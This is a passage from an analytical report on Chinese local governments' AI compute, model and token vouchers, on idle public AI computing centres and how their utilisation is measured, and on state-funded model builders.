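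A compute voucher sounds like a coupon, but it usually works as a partial refund. Beijing's rules for 2024, *算力券补贴政策申报说明*, describe the procedure:

1. A company signs a contract to rent AI compute from an unrelated supplier. The contract has to state the amount of compute, the payment and the dates, at a price in line with the market.
2. The company applies through the website of the city's data exchange for a voucher worth up to 20 percent of the contract.
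3. It hands in invoices or proof of payment, a statement from the supplier, and evidence such as screenshots of the compute it used.
4. The bureau checks the documents and pays. No company can receive more than 2 million yuan in a calendar year.

Only software, information service and manufacturing companies registered in Beijing could apply, and only if they had no other compute subsidy from the city. They had to use the compute for models serving particular industries, such as medicine, law or transport, which seems to exclude general chatbots. They also had to promise to stay in Beijing for five years. A company that broke its promises had six months to return all the money. The voucher was therefore a way to attract investment (招商引资) as well as a discount on compute.

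Voucher rules differ from place to place. Jiangxi, a poorer inland province, has province-wide rules that let universities and research institutes apply as well as companies, and the government pays through a provincial computing platform. Some cities limit where a firm can spend its voucher. *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, describes vouchers that are good only on a local platform. The platform may work poorly with a company's existing software, and the engineers' time spent on moving can cost more than the discount saves.

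Shanghai now checks claims in more detail, following the procedure in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The city plans four rounds of applications a year. District officials review each application first, an accounting firm audits the spending, and inspectors can compare any entry with the computer's logs, which record start and finish times to the second. The sample form shows a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used them 88 percent of the time. Applicants must also list their core researchers and state whether each one pays tax in Shanghai. This requirement fits the tax explanation of local subsidies better than the promotion theory, but one column on a form is weak evidence.

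The city budget pays for the voucher, the company using the compute pays the rest of the bill, and the supplier receives the full price. The supplier can still lose money. In *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), the manager of an unnamed local state-owned company told *Liaowang*, a magazine of the Xinhua news agency, that one important task of the company's computing centre was to help the government attract investment. The government wanted cheap compute, and the state company had to provide it because private suppliers refused. The subsidy went only to users, so the centre just covered its running costs and could not pay for the depreciation of its equipment. Public money therefore lowers the price through the voucher and also, less visibly, through the state company's losses.

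Some cities help suppliers directly. Hangzhou's measures of July 2024 subsidise interest on loans for new computing facilities by up to 1.5 percentage points, capped at 10 million yuan a year per company.

### The spread to other cities

By March 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised compute vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000 (about 1 to 2 million yuan). Beijing's cap was at the top of this range. The *Financial Times* took these values from official announcements, and Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers* relayed its report.

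The immediate reason for the vouchers was a shortage of chips. American export controls had cut off the supply of Nvidia's best chips, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance restricted rentals, reserving most of their advanced chips for themselves and important customers. Two employees of Alibaba Cloud said most of its advanced chips had gone to other parts of the Alibaba group. One founder complained that cloud companies had cancelled contracts to "hog the GPUs for themselves". A start-up might therefore depend on a company with a competing model for its chips. China Economic Review's *China offers AI ‘vouchers’ to start-ups* described the vouchers as a way to level the playing field.

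Vouchers do not increase the supply of chips, however, so if every start-up in a city can pay a fifth more for the same scarce machines, suppliers can raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy. Vouchers help most where compute is available but expensive, or where a city has its own computing centre that needs customers. Cao Peng, who runs the cloud business of the online retailer JD, said at that month's national political meetings that China needed more advanced chips of its own.

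The central government also encouraged the vouchers. After a meeting in December 2023, the NDRC included them in its guidance for a national scheme to build computing centres in the west of the country, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. Beijing's plan came two months before the guidance, so some cities may have copied the capital, others may have copied each other, and others may have followed the NDRC's suggestion. Distinguishing between these reasons would require more than a list of 17 cities. One would also need the date of each city's first voucher and the standing of its rivals.

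The amounts grew as the vouchers spread. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that vouchers covered 10 to 30 percent of a purchase on average, usually capped at 1 to 10 million yuan per organisation per year. It also notes that most model developers relied mainly on private funding, and that some subsidies were open to companies outside AI.

### Shanghai's billion yuan

In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth a total of one billion yuan. *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) summarises the scheme, and the Chinese text of the measures gives the full terms.

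| Voucher | Total | Maximum share | Limit per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: renting AI chips | 600 million yuan | 30% of the rent from the city; up to 100% for at most one year with district money | None stated |
| Model: paying to use someone else's model | 300 million yuan | 50% of the contract | 5 million yuan |
| Data: buying text, images or other training material | 100 million yuan | 30% of the contract | 5 million yuan |

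A company that rents 10 million yuan of compute and gets the full 30 percent back pays 7 million. If the city and district agree to cover all its rent for the first year, it pays nothing that year and 7 million the next, assuming it rents the same amount and still qualifies for the ordinary rate. The measures reserve the most generous treatment for young and small companies but do not specify how the city and district split the cost.

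Shanghai also planned "AI towns", districts where many AI companies would work close together at low cost. Eligible companies there can receive up to 1 million yuan of each type of voucher, covering up to 100 percent of the cost. A compute voucher could therefore pay all of a 1 million yuan compute bill, but at most a tenth of a 10 million yuan bill.

A 30 percent subsidy discourages waste more than a 100 percent subsidy does, because a company that pays 70 percent of its own bill loses a good deal of money if it trains a useless model, whereas a company with free compute loses only its engineers' time. Shanghai can verify from its logs that the chips were busy, but not that anyone needed the model. The checks also leave some room for discretion. At the Xuhui model-building hub, which Shanghai opened in September 2023, the operating company certifies that each tenant is developing well and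 recommends what share of the tenant's rent the government should pay.

### Whether vouchers could have caused companies to enter

Vouchers could add companies to the race only by drawing in those that would otherwise have stayed out. The typical voucher of March 2024 was worth between 1 and 2 percent of the cost of using a thousand chips for a month, which was reportedly $12 million. That is nearly $17 an hour per chip, a high price for rented machines. Even if the real price was a quarter of this, the voucher would have covered only 5 to 9 percent of the computing bill, and the company would also have had to pay for engineers and data.

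Subsidy caps explain much of this. At a scale of $12 million, or about 86 million yuan, the amount a company would have to pay itself differs greatly between schemes. The table below includes two more schemes from within Beijing. Beijing E-Town, a development zone, has 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers, according to its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). Officials in Beijing's "sub-centre", an administrative area east of the old city, proposed a much smaller scheme in a draft from October 2025.

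| Scheme | Highest rate and yearly cap | Company pays on a bill of 10 million yuan | Company pays on a bill of 86 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2024 | 20%, 2 million yuan | 8 million | 84 million |
| Shanghai, 2025, ordinary rate | 30%, no stated cap | 7 million | 60.2 million |
| Beijing sub-centre, 2025 draft | 30%, 500,000 yuan | 9.5 million | 85.5 million |
| Beijing E-Town, 2026 | 30%, 20 million yuan | 7 million | 66 million |

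Beijing's 2024 voucher made almost no difference to a company building a large foundation model, but it could have substantially helped a ten-person firm that expected to spend half a million yuan on compute to fine-tune an existing model for hospitals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly concludes that vouchers can support smaller, specialised models or a start-up's running costs, but that governments did not design them to pay for training large general models. So the early vouchers probably added more to the total number of "large models" than to the number of duplicate foundation models.

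Under Shanghai's scheme, a subsidy of 25.8 million yuan on a bill of 86 million could affect a large builder's decision, and the total of 600 million would pay for about 23 such subsidies. But Shanghai announced these terms more than two years after the rush began, so although they may have kept some companies going, they cannot be the reason those companies started.

Besides vouchers, Shanghai also promises, under the same measures, up to 500 million yuan over three to five years to a new research institution headed by a leading scientist, and up to 50 million yuan for a project in a key technology. One such award could have paid for a serious attempt at a foundation model. Entry by government-founded laboratories therefore differs from entry by private firms with vouchers.

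Beijing's 2025 rules also put some vouchers out of reach of new companies. Model-training projects qualified only if they used at least 80 million yuan of compute. A company offering a platform for other firms' models had to meet the same minimum, have more than 500 subsidised business users and handle at least a trillion tokens a day. These vouchers went to companies that were already large, and may have let weak ones among them postpone a decision to stop.

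### From building models to using them

City policy in 2023 aimed mainly to get models built. Shanghai's measures of October that year, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2023), promised to help local organisations create internationally competitive models, with special rewards for major results. Beijing's first subsidies were for training.

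Subsidies for using models became common in 2024, when many cities and provinces introduced model vouchers, which pay part of the price when a company uses an existing model over the internet or buys a license to run one itself. Companies can spend the vouchers only on models that have completed the filing with the internet regulator. By July 2025 Shanghai was putting 300 million yuan into model vouchers under a policy on expanding the use of AI.

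A hospital software company that spends a model voucher on Alibaba's model has less reason to train its own. Model vouchers may reduce duplication and bring customers to the remaining builders, but they may also keep more sellers in business than would survive if customers paid full price. Compute vouchers belong partly to both periods, because companies can use the same rented chips to train a model or to run one.

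Governments kept paying for new models, however. In May 2025 Beijing offered up to 30 million yuan to developers of models that led the field in China or abroad, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025). Some rewards depended on filing. The draft for Beijing's sub-centre offered up to 1 million yuan for a newly filed generative AI service that worked well in practice. Beijing's 2026 voucher rules list four grounds for applying, one of which is a model or agent filed since the beginning of the year.

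A reward of 1 million yuan is too small to pay for a foundation model, but it could easily be enough for a company to file a fine-tuned one. Some of the growth in filings since 2025 may therefore be due to subsidies for filing.

In 2026 the subsidies shifted to tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for. Shanghai's 2026 notice also calls its model voucher a "Token voucher". According to Huxiu, an entrepreneur who bought a cup of coffee in one Wuhan innovation park received 200,000 free tokens, worth perhaps a dollar. China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, partly because of agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Shijie Wang's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens for one task as a chatbot does in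 an ordinary session.

### Companies that moved for the money

*Liaowang*'s investigation, which Xinhua circulated in early May 2026, is the most direct account of how cities competed through these subsidies. It found that using computing power to attract investment had become common, on widely differing terms. One southern city offered a company up to 10 million yuan a year for training, while a provincial capital in the north-east offered at most 1 million. In some of the richest cities of the Yangtze delta, the region around Shanghai, vouchers covered half the cost of compute, and in some places a company could combine subsidies from several levels of government.

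A software firm in Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai, set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered compute subsidies and help finding a partner with computing power. Other companies opened branches just to qualify for subsidies. A government official told the reporters that in the rush to attract investment, it was hard to judge calmly whether such a company could help the local economy. An official at another city's development and reform commission worried about companies that took the money and then failed or disappeared, leaving few assets for the government to recover.

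When a company moves from Suzhou to Shanghai for a voucher, Shanghai gains a company but China does not. The subsidy may still help the company do more, but the part that only pays for the move is a loss to the country. A new branch with no staff is worse, because even the city gains little.

The clearest case of copying is a manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta with little local demand for AI compute. Because neighbouring cities kept raising their subsidies, it introduced its own vouchers to match, but could not hand them all out. Local officials told reporters they knew they should develop AI within their means, but feared missing an opportunity and falling behind "brother cities", a common phrase for places of similar standing.

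The officials' explanation fits the model of two mayors better than anything in the voucher rules does, because the city changed its policy in response to its neighbours although its own needs had not changed. But the officials spoke of opportunity and of the gap with other cities, and *Liaowang* gives no evidence that anyone's promotion depended on the vouchers. It also does not state whether the neighbours were in the same province. If the city was in Jiangsu and copied Shanghai or Hangzhou, its mayor was matching officials who were not his rivals for a post, and fear of missing out would explain the decision more simply. Unspent vouchers also cost a city little, since it pays only when a company claims them. The cost is much higher when a city reacts to its neighbours by building a computing centre that then stands partly idle.

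*Liaowang* does not name these cities or count how many acted this way. Its reporters worked for state media while the central government was discouraging wasteful local competition, so they had reason to look for bad examples. But the officials' account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on their own conduct.

The magazine's evidence on what companies wanted is mixed. A Suzhou company that makes chip-design software moved its headquarters to Shanghai in early 2026. Its deputy general manager, Yao Feng, said it moved because of the city's concentration of related companies and its support for trying out new products. He said companies needed these more than compute subsidies, and several others told the reporters much the same. If they are right, a poor city cannot build an AI industry by copying Shanghai's vouchers, because it cannot copy the rest of what Shanghai offers.

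### Subsidies since May 2026

Some local governments continued their subsidies after *Liaowang*'s warning. On 14 July, Beijing E-Town opened a platform that deducts the subsidy from a company's bill when it uses a model. According to Beijing E-Town (2026), the maximum subsidy is 65 percent, on top of a bulk discount. Companies no longer have to pay first and wait for a refund, or negotiate a separate contract for each model.

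Eight days later Yangzhou, a city in Jiangsu, announced token vouchers of up to 500,000 yuan a year for each applicant. The scheme's budget is 10 million yuan a year, enough for twenty companies to receive the maximum. On 5 August Beijing offered up to 20 million yuan towards a company's compute rent and up to 5 million for using tokens in practical applications. The city's 2024 compute voucher was capped at 2 million. The following week Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offered companies with a filed model or algorithm half the cost of running or improving their models, up to 1.5 million yuan a year. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) lists these schemes and quotes the economist Wang Peng, who argues that different local experiments can produce methods for other places to adopt and help regions to specialise.

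Some cities specialise. Guiyang, a south-western city with many data centres, offers 140 million yuan in compute vouchers to companies anywhere in China, according to Huxiu. Companies do not have to move there, so Guiyang is competing more for data-centre customers than for company headquarters. The subsidies in Yangzhou and Haizhu, by contrast, resemble each other and cover similar costs.

Small companies may not get much of the new money. In April 2026, Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, announced a yearly budget of 50 million yuan, including 10 million for token vouchers, 10 million for compute vouchers and 5 million for a community of one-person AI companies. According to Huxiu, a firm can claim a compute voucher only if it had at least 5 million yuan in revenue the previous year or has a team of at least 20. Most of the one-person companies the district hopes to attract would not qualify.

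Token subsidies also create a new opportunity for fraud. Huxiu describes warnings in several local audit reports that a company could register in a city where it does no real work and run up token use on a local platform to collect the subsidy. When the government covers only part of the bill, the company profits only if the platform secretly returns some of the payment. This is presumably why Beijing and Shanghai require suppliers to have no ties to the applicant. Under Beijing's 2026 rules, this means no shared ownership, no common directors or managers and no agreement to share revenue.

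## Public AI computing centres: built in a rush, left idle, then partly filled

A city with its own AI computing centre (智算中心), a data centre equipped with AI chips, can use vouchers to attract customers to it. The centres cost far more than the vouchers. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary on Huxiu, puts the combined investment in 128 projects from early 2025 at more than 430 billion yuan. That averages about 3.4 billion yuan per project, more than three times the total value of Shanghai's vouchers.

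### Who built the centres and how they meant to earn money

The central government encouraged the construction of these centres. The National Development and Reform Commission classed AI computing centres as "new infrastructure" in 2020, and soon afterwards launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a scheme to move computing work from the crowded east coast to inland provinces with cheap power. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set national targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

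Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates the rush to the spring of 2023, when companies began stockpiling chips after OpenAI released GPT-4. Huawei and state-owned firms such as China Mobile built centres with local governments' support, and speculators followed. National plans called for 50 AI computing centres by 2025, but by one estimate 70 new ones were already under construction by September 2024, according to Light Reading's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024). This overshoot fits Zhou's account, in which targets grow as they pass down the levels of government, but companies chasing the same profit could also have caused it.

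Some of those companies came from unrelated trades. Litong Electronics, in Jiangsu, stamps precision metal parts. In May 2025 the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked the company to explain its results, and it replied in 利通电子's *关于上海证券交易所对公司2024年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2025). Revenue and profit margins in its new compute business had risen sharply in 2024 while its older businesses shrank. The group's profit, leaving out one-off items, still fell by 71 percent to 5.9 million yuan. A newcomer could evidently do well from renting out compute, at least for a year, but not well enough to offset the decline in its other businesses.

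Public money reached the builders in several ways. Local governments offered subsidies, tax benefits and lower rents, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in The Strategist, from an Australian policy institute. State-owned companies bought servers themselves, and some cities set up investment funds. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan fund and has paid out just over half of it, mainly for power and compute, as 张 and 徐 (2026) reported in the national statistics bureau's newspaper.

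A centre earns money by renting out chips. It usually charges by the server and month for pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, and by the chip and hour for fine-tuning or running a model, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Many of the costs continue whether or not anyone rents the chips. One centre in western China with about a thousand chips cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. If every chip were in use all year, that would come to about 3.4 yuan per chip-hour. At 30 percent use, the centre would have to charge more than 11 yuan per chip-hour to break even.

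### The reports of empty centres

In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation by its China reporter, Caiwei Chen, which AIwire summarised in *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Chen interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips). She found that many newly built centres stood empty, and reported that companies and governments had announced over 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024.

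*Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, reported similar figures, with nearly 150 AI computing centre projects in operation at the end of 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Most of the 500 had therefore not been completed when the reports of empty halls began.

Chen also reported that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. She attributed this figure to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, so it is a press estimate of the upper limit, not an official statistic. A broader version of the claim appeared in a 2026 report by the bank JPMorgan, which mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of all China's data centres might be idle. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, objects that this estimate lumps AI centres together with supercomputers and ordinary data centres.

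An unused share of 80 percent is probably too high as a national average, since later estimates put average use at 30 to 37 percent, which leaves 63 to 70 percent unused. But 80 percent is plausible for the worst sites. *Science and Technology Daily* reported that the western centre with the 30 million yuan bill had filled less than half its racks (the cabinets that hold servers) and used less than 30 percent of its installed servers. A centre that has filled half its racks and uses 30 percent of those servers is using only 15 percent of its planned capacity.

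### Why the customers did not come

That centre stood more than 20 kilometres outside its city, where land was cheap and the weather cool. Irene and Nick argue in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that planners overrated such advantages. They cite an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a large AI data centre, because chips and construction cost much more. Solar power in the west can cost 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east, but even that difference would save less than 3 percent of the total.

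Distance also slows the connection, though critics often overstate the problem. The academy puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for a text chatbot, 100 for a talking robot and 200 for making an image. It also reports that data could travel between the national computing hubs in about 20 milliseconds by 2025. Training can tolerate even longer delays because no user is waiting for each answer. Remote sites away from the hubs had more trouble because they lacked fibre-optic cable and had to pay more to move large amounts of data. They also had few customers nearby.

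Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, shows that an inland site can attract customers. It has cheap power, is fairly close to Beijing and has drawn large technology companies. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that the city's operating and planned data centres have a total capacity of 12.5 gigawatts, more than ten times the 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. This comparison overstates the city's growth because only the larger figure includes planned centres.

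Many centres had the wrong chips. American export controls pushed builders towards Chinese processors, but most AI developers had written their software for Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with Nvidia chips. Moving a model to another chip takes engineers' time, and the model may then run slowly. Mixing brands makes large training runs harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Guancha estimates that a cluster of 1,000 chips with poor connections and crude scheduling may do less work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

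Mixed chips can still be used together. China Mobile's Shandong branch runs 1,024 processors of two generations from the same Chinese maker as one pool. It uses them to run models, which is easier to divide among machines than training them.

Skilled staff might have solved more of these problems, but few worked in the regions where the centres were. In 2021 north, east and south China together had 87.5 percent of the country's data-centre specialists. Light Reading described operators who lacked the skills for complex AI work and had overestimated demand. The academy calls the general pattern "heavy on construction, light on operation".

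The largest change was in what customers wanted. Guancha notes that local governments planned centres for training large models in 2023 and 2024 because they expected demand from model builders to continue. Serious training runs soon became too large for a typical local centre. By 2025, according to the academy, pre-training a general model with over a hundred billion parameters required about ten thousand advanced chips working together. A small local centre, with perhaps 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second), could fine-tune or run models a tenth of that size.

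In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. Developers who could download R1 had less reason to train a competitor. Sixth Tone cites an *Economic Observer* report that only about a tenth of the 144 companies that registered models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Local governments had planned the computing centres for the builders of duplicate models, so the centres lost their intended customers as those companies stopped training.

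Officials' targets may explain why building went on regardless. 赛格大道 argues that local governments judge projects by money invested, racks and petaflops, while companies look at chip-hours sold and the cost of running a model. A mayor can report success on all three government measures the day a centre opens, before it has any customers. These measures are easy to count, as the promotion theory requires, but the commentary cites no appraisal document that rewards officials for petaflops.

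### The recovery in demand

China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, about 40 percent more than three months earlier. Companies needed chips to run models for paying users, and the leading suppliers had little spare capacity. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said almost none of the chips in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. The Huxiu commentary on the compute bubble reports that leading platforms use 90 to 95 percent of their capacity, and that one of them, Paratera, increased its profit more than eightfold in 2025.

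The new demand did not reach every centre. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced capacity while lower-grade machines sit idle, and blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between suppliers and customers. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that a manager at a local network company told a Shanghai conference in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. A Tencent speaker said demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

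*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by tracking more than a thousand Chinese data centres building by building. It finds high vacancy but rejects the idea that "China is empty". The industry developed by renting space to many small customers, while AI firms want whole buildings. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the capacity that developers have delivered, and rents nearly all of that share.

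Some cities have tried to connect idle centres to customers elsewhere. Wuxi, in Jiangsu, built a platform that joins 20 centres with a combined 3,555 petaflops. By late 2025 it had served 17 companies in deals worth 24 million yuan, less than the annual running cost of one western centre. The centres may also have sold compute outside the platform.

### What the utilisation figures count

In mid-2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, and the "overall utilization rate" of its computing facilities was 71.4 percent, according to industry ministry figures that Xinhua reported in August. In September 赛格大道 described an unnamed park in western China that used less than half its capacity over the year and had filled under a fifth of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips.

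Individual sites can do much worse than the national average, but the figures also measure different things. Xinhua does not define the ministry's rate, but it is probably the share of racks that contain equipment, whether or not anyone is using it. A Chinese government plan of July 2024 set a target of filling at least 60 percent of data-centre racks by the end of 2025, which English-language articles, including The Strategist's, call a "utilisation" target. The ministry's rate also seems to cover ordinary data centres, not just AI ones.

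The academy has a more demanding measure, based on chip-hours. 赛格大道 reports that AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. The count must leave out most of China's chips, because about 430,000 chips running all year (8,760 hours each) would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and Chinese buyers bought more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone. It presumably omits the chips that the big internet companies run for themselves, which are likely to be the busiest.

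Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, put the utilisation of GPUs in Chinese AI centres at under 30 percent. He multiplied the chips' average load, about half, by their average working speed, about 60 percent of the rated speed. The Huxiu commentary wrongly concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on compute goes on idle machines. By Zhang's numbers, even a fully loaded centre would reach only 60 percent. The academy considers 40 to 50 percent of the theoretical maximum a good result for a large training cluster, because chips lose time waiting for data from one another.

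On these figures, a hypothetical centre with room for 1,000 chips would have 714 installed. Customers would be using half of them, or 357, at any moment, and those chips would run at 60 percent of their rated speed, doing the work of about 214 chips at full speed.

| Measure | In the example | Result | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space filled | 714 of 1,000 places | 71.4% | 71.4%, industry ministry, mid-2026 |
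| Chip-hours in use | 357 of 714 chips | 50% | 36.8%, the academy, 2025 |
| Work done by installed chips | 214 of 714 | 30% | Under 30%, Zhang, 2026 |
| Work done by the whole centre | 214 of 1,000 | 21% | None |

All four results describe the same centre on the same day, so it is accurate to call it 71 percent full or to say that it does about a fifth of the work it could. None of the four results shows whether customers pay enough to cover the centre's costs. Guancha lists this commercial measure separately, as one of five kinds of utilisation.

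The sources of these numbers have interests too. Tencent Cloud competes with local centres, so its managers have a reason to call them badly run. The AI research institute of Inspur, a large server maker, also estimates average use at about 30 percent, though Inspur would presumably prefer to report that its customers need more servers. The best evidence that the problem was real may come from the academy. It belongs to the ministry that promoted the building, yet it acknowledges in its report that centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular need to become more useful.

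Figures from individual centres need the same care. The academy reports that the small centre in Lichuan passed a "fill rate" of 80 percent within three months of opening its DeepSeek service. Xinhua later reported "utilization exceeding 80 percent", which may be the same measure. The centre has about 150 petaflops, less than 0.01 percent of the national total. An AI and supercomputing centre in Ningbo, on the Zhejiang coast, has reported use above 80 percent since it opened in January 2023, with just over 40 organisations as customers. A centre small enough for local demand can evidently fill up with a few dozen users.

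### Whether the chips of 2023 can serve the demand of 2026

By the academy's count, China's AI capacity grew from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 2,185 a year later, so nearly two thirds of the mid-2026 capacity was less than a year old. A high national utilisation rate in 2026 could therefore come mostly from new machines, and it does not show that the 2023 centres have filled up.

Older chips still have uses. Running a model takes much less calculation than training it, and the academy says that memory and the speed of moving data matter more. A centre that could never train a leading model may still run a small one for a hospital or a tourist office. Better software can also increase a chip's output. China Telecom's engineers raised the output per chip of DeepSeek's largest model to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level on new Huawei machines in Guangdong, though older machines may have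 less room for improvement.

But large models need a lot of memory, and newer chips produce more tokens for the same electricity. According to the Huxiu commentary, new chip generations now arrive about every 12 months, and owners may have to write off AI equipment within two years. Chinese technology companies have meanwhile rented or built capacity abroad. ByteDance has invested more than $2.1 billion in the Malaysian state of Johor alone. Export controls partly explain this, because foreign centres can offer Nvidia chips that Chinese ones cannot buy. The move abroad also means that the companies with the greatest demand do not regard the idle chips at home as a substitute.

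Sixth Tone compares the empty centres to the "dark fibre" of the late 1990s, when American companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of it lay unused for years, until later internet companies bought capacity on it cheaply. The comparison fits a centre's building and power supply better than its chips, because a chip from 2023 may be worth little by 2028, while cable laid in 1999 could still carry data ten years later.

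Once an owner has paid for a chip, running it is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if it can't compete with newer chips. A centre can therefore be full in 2026 even if building it in 2023 was a bad investment.

### Who bears the loss

The state-owned operator that spoke to *Liaowang* does not earn enough rent to cover depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its equipment. For example, if a company spends 100 million yuan on servers that last five years, they lose 20 million yuan in value each year. If the rent covers only electricity, the company has no money to replace the servers when they wear out. If they last only two years, the annual loss is 50 million yuan.

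The city government owns the company, so the public bears the loss, but the loss does not have to appear in the city's budget as a subsidy. This is a soft budget constraint in practice, because a private owner would raise the price or close the centre.

Some local governments found ways to spread the cost. After the central government restricted new centres built by local governments and state-owned firms, some places had private companies take the lead, using a mix of building and renting, and made them partly responsible for attracting investment. Elsewhere, state-owned companies bought servers and offered local compute without formally building a centre. The head of one such company told *Liaowang* that this put little pressure on its cash flow and left it with GPUs as assets. Owning the GPUs is an advantage only if they keep their value. In one place that did build a large centre, local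 demand was less than a third of its capacity.

Losses at a listed private company are easier to see. Sinnet, a data-centre operator in Beijing, added a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and lost 759 million yuan on revenue of 7.18 billion. It had filled about 60 percent of its racks, the level the government set as a national target. Empty racks may not explain the whole loss. Sinnet's shareholders can read about the loss and sell their shares, but residents of a city with a loss-making computing centre have no similar way to avoid its losses.

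### Building in towns and counties in 2026

Construction continued despite reports of idle centres. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to National Data Administration figures reported by 赛格大道. If the administration counts centres the same way as *Science and Technology Daily*, the number in use had more than tripled in eighteen months.

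Lower levels of government also took up projects. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, at one point planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. In July 2026 officials announced a data and computing park worth 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in the city of Dongguan. They aim to finish it by 2030. The same month, Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reported that Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre. That phase has 15,000 petaflops, a hundred times the capacity of Lichuan's centre, and the finished centre will have twice as much.

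Jiashan borders Shanghai, so its centre can seek customers in one of China's richest cities, and Dongguan is near Shenzhen and Guangzhou. These sites avoid the worst mistake of the earlier western projects, but they will still compete with bigger neighbours. Deng (2026) reported in *China, long seen as the world’s factory* that Beijing had 82,000 petaflops by the middle of 2026 and planned to add another 50,000 by the end of the year. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had about 125,000 petaflops and has set aside 128 million yuan a year to support AI and compute, according to 廉 (2026).

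The latest city plans do not show whether rivalry is behind the new projects, because cities would list much the same industries whether they were copying one another or following central policy. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their five-year plans for 2026 to 2030, according to a research institute at the business news group Yicai. More cities mention the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft (257) and advanced equipment (217).

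## State laboratories and state-owned companies that built their own models

China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned phone companies with large AI computing centres, trained their own language models, as did several publicly funded laboratories. The laboratories have no shareholders, so they offer the closest test of whether anyone builds a duplicate model without investors who expect a profit. The phone companies are a less clear test because, although the state controls both, each has a Hong Kong-listed arm with outside shareholders and sells computing power to customers who may want a model to go with it.

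### Three publicly funded laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in November 2018 as a non-profit body sponsored by the science ministry, the Beijing government and the city's Party committee. In December 2020 the academy and Tsinghua University released CPM, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks. Ding and Xiao list it as China's first large pre-trained model, so it did not duplicate an earlier Chinese one. Huawei later compared its own PanGu-α with CPM.

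The academy's researchers still felt pressure to compete, though not from shareholders. In April 2022, a 200-page review of research on large models, with nearly a hundred co-authors, was found to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section. Ding and Xiao link the affair to pressure to keep up with top laboratories on publications, which is not the same as pressure to build models.

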